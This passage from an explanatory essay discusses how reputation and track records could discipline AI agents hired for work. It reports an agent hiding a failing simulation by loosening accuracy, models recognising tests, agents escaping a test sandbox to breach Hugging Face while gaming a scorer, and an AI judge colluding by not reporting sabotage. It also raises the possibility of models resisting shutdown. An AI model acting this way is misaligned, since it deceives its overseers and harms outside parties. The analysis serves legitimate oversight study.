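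These results are theoretical, and Gatta and colleagues chose the numbers rather than measuring them. The simplified version also assumes that an agent that restarts stays small. If a restarted agent could rebuild its reputation within a few weeks, an established agent would have more reason to cheat than the table suggests.

### Good at which job?

Even an honest record may cover the wrong kind of work. In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) imagine a client who needs a security audit of financial software that holds $10 million. One agent has fixed bugs in 500 programs with a success rate of 92%. Another has fixed only 50 but has also done 30 security audits with a success rate of 85%, which human experts confirmed. A single overall score would favour the first agent, although its record is little evidence of how well it audits.

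Chishti and colleagues propose keeping a separate record for each type of work and giving more weight to results that were checked thoroughly. If an automatic scanner had judged that the first agent passed ten audits, those results would count for less than the expert reviews. They have not yet tested this design, but it addresses a real problem. Research on what Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the "jagged technological frontier" found that an AI system can do well at one task and badly at another that looks equally difficult to a person.

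Separate records are more relevant but also shorter. Chance alone would typically move a success rate of 92% by about one percentage point with 500 results, and a rate of 85% by about six or seven points with 30 results. The client should prefer the second agent for the audit, but be less surprised if that agent does much better or worse than its record.

New agents have no track record. Acea solved this problem by giving newcomers an average score, while Chishti and colleagues suggest larger deposits, harmless practice jobs or demonstrations. Software has an advantage here because an agent can do a hundred sample audits before anyone hires it.

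### A simulated job market

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, built a market that keeps a separate reputation for each type of task. In every round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve one of its skills. Clients weigh the agent's reputation $q$ against its price as a share of their budget, $x$, so the market combines choice by record with choice by bid. Apart from some random variation, they rank the bids by

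$$q^{0.6}\,x^{-0.4}$$

Eight language models competed with two simple programs for 16 jobs per round over 100 rounds. These are some of the results:

| Agent | Market share | Reputation (out of 5) | Average winning bid, share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | 3.34 | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 2.80 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 3.36 | 73% |
| Program that always bids on the best-paid jobs | 5.2% | 3.33 | 80% |
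| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7% | 2.68 | 86% |

The agents with the best reputations did not get the most work. GPT-OSS-120B got the most by bidding low. Under the clients' formula, bidding 55% of the budget instead of all of it helps an agent as much as a 49% higher reputation. GPT-5 came second with one of the lowest reputations in the market.

An agent can also become better at winning jobs without becoming better at doing them, so its popularity can mislead clients about its quality. In another experiment, all the language-model agents used GPT-5, but some were told to assess their own chances, study their rivals and plan ahead. Each of these agents won 14.3% of the market, compared with 9.7% for each agent told only to reason step by step. The first group's reputations were slightly lower, at 2.83 against 2.97, and their winning bids were slightly higher. They probably chose more carefully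 which jobs to bid for.

The rules of the market also affected the agents' behaviour. When they could see the previous round's winning prices, they trained less and undercut each other, and late in the game the average winning bid fell from 71% of the budget to 61%. When pay depended on the quality of the work, the clients' average benefit roughly doubled, from 0.31 to 0.66 on the simulation's scale. Most models of elections rule out this kind of payment, but someone who hires an AI agent can often use it.

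Chiu and colleagues tested how language models bid and when they train, but not how well they do the jobs. In the main experiments, a formula determined the quality of each job from a hidden skill level. No agent could cheat a client or return under a new name, so the results don't show whether reputation would prevent either.

### What an update does to a record

The bus town example assumes that a firm's type never changes, but a developer can replace a model overnight while the name on the registry stays the same. Mittal proposes discarding the old evidence and running a new test whenever the version changes.

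That may be too strict, since many updates change very little. Suppose that an update leaves the agent's type alone with probability $1-u$, and otherwise amounts to drawing a new agent from the pool. If the buyer's estimate that the agent is a good type was $\pi$ before the update, it should afterwards be

$$(1-u)\,\pi+u\,\pi_0$$

where $\pi_0$ is the share of good types in the pool. With $\pi_0=0.3$ and $u=0.2$, an estimate of 0.90 falls to 0.78, which is still far better than a stranger's. Mittal's rule amounts to setting $u=1$.

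Erasing an agent's whole record after an update would also create bad incentives. A developer with a poor record could erase it by releasing a trivial update, while one with a good record would hesitate to fix a small fault. Under the formula, an estimate of 0.05 rises only to 0.10, so an agent with a bad history still ranks below a new one.

Buyers may not know about an update, because a provider can change the model without announcing it. The simulated job market partly remedies this by making old results count for less. If each new result reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 15%, a result has only a fifth of its original weight after ten more jobs. The buyer then notices a change fairly quickly, but never has a long record to rely on.

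Updates can also be a reason to keep an agent that has failed. The developer may find and fix the cause within days, and a buyer who has already switched to another agent would not benefit from the fix.

### What copies do to a record

An AI model can work for thousands of clients at once, so its track record grows very quickly if they share what they learn. The council in the bus example sees one result a year, so it would need a decade to observe the eight good years and two bad ones that would raise its estimate of a firm from 0.30 to 0.92. Ten copies of an agent could produce the same evidence in a day.

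The ten results are weaker evidence if the copies all made the same mistake for the same reason. Mittal notes that agents with similar training tend to fail on the same inputs, so asking several of them for a second opinion may not help much. Copies of a model can also behave differently if their instructions or tools differ, as GPT-5 did in the job market. A buyer should therefore ask for the record of the whole agent, including its instructions and tools, not just the model's.

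Copies can also weaken the buyer's position, because replacing an agent with another copy of itself changes nothing. This is the situation in Ferejohn's model and in the single-model groups of Seyedin and colleagues. A buyer who looks only at names on a registry may not realise that the challenger is the same model as the incumbent.

One well-regarded agent can also take most of the work, because it isn't limited by its number of drivers as a bus firm is. Chiu and colleagues measured how unequally the market divided the work, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every agent gets the same amount and close to 1 if one agent gets everything. It was 0.70 with one type of skill and fell to 0.24 with 64 types, because agents could then specialise. The agents in this test acted at random, so the inequality came from the market's rules rather than from clever bidding. If the leader takes every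 job, its rivals can't build a record, and the buyer has no proven alternative when the leader gets worse.

### Giving up after one mistake

Buyers also have to interpret a track record sensibly, and people seem to judge machines harshly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) described how people drop algorithms after seeing them err. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) likewise warn that people quickly lose trust in automation after an unexpected error.

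Abandoning an AI agent after one mistake can lead to more mistakes overall. Suppose the agent gets 95% of tasks right and the available human gets 90% right. Over 1,000 tasks, a manager who kept the agent would see about 50 mistakes. The agent's first mistake would come at task 20 on average, and a manager who then switched permanently to the human would see about 99 in total.

Dropping an agent after one error is sometimes reasonable. A single mistake can show that the agent lacks a skill it claimed to have, and if a thousand copies are doing the same job, they may all be making that mistake. A buyer should care more about the kind of mistake than about the fact that a machine made it.

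In the bus town, excessive anger could even help, because it made the threat to dismiss a promising firm believable. Harshness toward an AI agent can help in this way only if someone on the other side responds to the threat.

### Does the threat of replacement discipline an AI?

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that AI systems have nothing to lose, unlike a bus firm, which can lose its contract. For example, an agent asked to fix a physics simulation that keeps failing could make it finish by loosening an accuracy setting, which would hide a real problem. A scientist would know that doing this might end her career, but the agent has no career, so the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it.

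One reply is that training supplies the incentive, since developers reward good behaviour and correct bad behaviour. DeBardeleben accepts that training improves what systems do but considers it a different mechanism, because an update changes the software after the incident, whereas the scientist fears the consequences while she is deciding what to do.

Another reply is that the developer wants to keep its customers and avoid being sued. DeBardeleben thinks this is partly right and that companies should be liable. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and something has to stop the agent from hiding the problem. The company therefore has to act on its incentive by restricting and checking the system.

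I think both sides are describing different parts of the same arrangement. The council needed the bus company, rather than its mechanics, to worry about the contract and to train and supervise the mechanics accordingly. If we treat the developer as the agent and the model as part of how the developer does its work, the theory of discipline still applies, but the threat is weaker in some respects.

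A single customer has little influence over a developer. If a developer has 10,000 equal customers, losing one costs it 0.01% of its income, which is too little to justify much extra training. Customers who share their records can threaten it with a larger loss. The developer also has to prepare the model in advance. Key's argument that an upcoming review encourages initiative therefore applies to AI only to the extent that training prepares the model for surprises.

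Experimental evidence on the models themselves is limited. They often broke fewer promises when a game was repeated, and agents in the simulated job market trained more when quality affected their pay, so models can respond to future rewards in a game. But groups with elected managers did no better than groups with permanent ones, so there is little sign that the models worked harder to keep a position.

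Developers could try to create a model that does care about being replaced. DeBardeleben warns that such a system might resist being switched off or hide its faults to keep its position. Opportunists in the bus town behaved similarly when they worked in the first year only so that they would be kept on for the second. A buyer has less leverage over an agent that is indifferent to replacement, but the agent's record should be easier to interpret, because it has no reason of its own to look better than it is.

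### Records that come from tests

Much of an AI agent's record comes from tests run before anyone hires it. These tests are fast and comparatively safe, but they predict little if the agent behaves differently in real use. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which leading models could, in controlled settings, recognise that they were being tested and adjust their behaviour.

Tests can also direct an agent's effort towards the score. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

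In the two-year example, a good first year raised the chance that a firm was a good type from 0.30 to 0.46. Suppose a test is as informative as that year, except that half of the opportunists recognise the test and do as well as good types. A pass then raises the chance only to 0.36. If all of them do, a pass leaves it at 0.30. The test may still show that the agent is capable of the work, since an agent can't pretend to have a skill it lacks, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the agent will use that skill when it thinks no one is checking.

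Results from real use avoid some of these problems, but somebody still has to judge them, and an AI judge may share the agent's faults. DeBardeleben describes simulations by Anthropic in which an agent sabotaged a training run it objected to. An AI judge reviewing the agent's actions chose not to report the sabotage because it had the same objection. Using a different model as the judge would reduce this risk, though models with similar training may still agree for the wrong reasons.

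### Letting authority grow with the record

A buyer can hire an agent without trusting it completely. Tomašev and colleagues propose a framework in which agents bid for a task and the buyer checks the certificates that support their claims. The contract states how the buyer will verify the result and what happens if the agent fails. If nobody could verify the result, the buyer divides the task into smaller parts until somebody can verify each one.

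After that, the agent's authority depends on its record. An agent with little history can make only small transactions and must work under supervision, while one with a strong history works largely on its own. If an agent's reputation suddenly drops, the system immediately cancels its permissions, along with any it has passed on to other agents. For sensitive work, such as healthcare, an agent gets access only for the duration of the task, and a person may have to approve that access first.

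This design gives newcomers a chance and limits the buyer's losses while it learns how good they are. In the bus town, the council could give a new firm one route for a year. If the firm ran it badly, the council would be paying for poor service on that route, but the rest of the town would still have its buses.

The framework is a proposal, and the models of cheating and job security suggest two ways it could go wrong. The first is that the agent's authority could grow faster than what it has to lose. In the example based on Gatta and colleagues, an agent with a discount factor of 0.90 stays honest while it handles less than €44,600. If the buyer never let it handle more than €40,000, honest work would be worth €24,000 to the agent and cheating €23,540. If the buyer raised the limit to €100,000 as a reward for good behaviour, the agent would gain more by taking the money. The buyer could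 not have predicted this from a perfect record on small jobs, because the agent had no reason to cheat on them.

The second problem is that supervision decreases just as the agent becomes most powerful. Acharya and colleagues found that job security can be a sensible reward for early effort, but their agents eventually stopped working. Tomašev and colleagues themselves point out that an agent can build a good reputation by accepting only easy jobs. An update could also give a different model the permissions its predecessor earned.

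DeBardeleben suggests that it is safer to decide how closely to supervise an agent by how much harm an action could do and how hard it would be to undo. A less capable model that can only propose changes may be safer than a more capable one that can make them directly. This approach is compatible with relying on track records if a good record gives an agent more freedom over reversible decisions but does not change who approves irreversible ones. For example, a council could let a bus firm with ten good years change its own timetable, but it should still insist on approving the sale of the depot.
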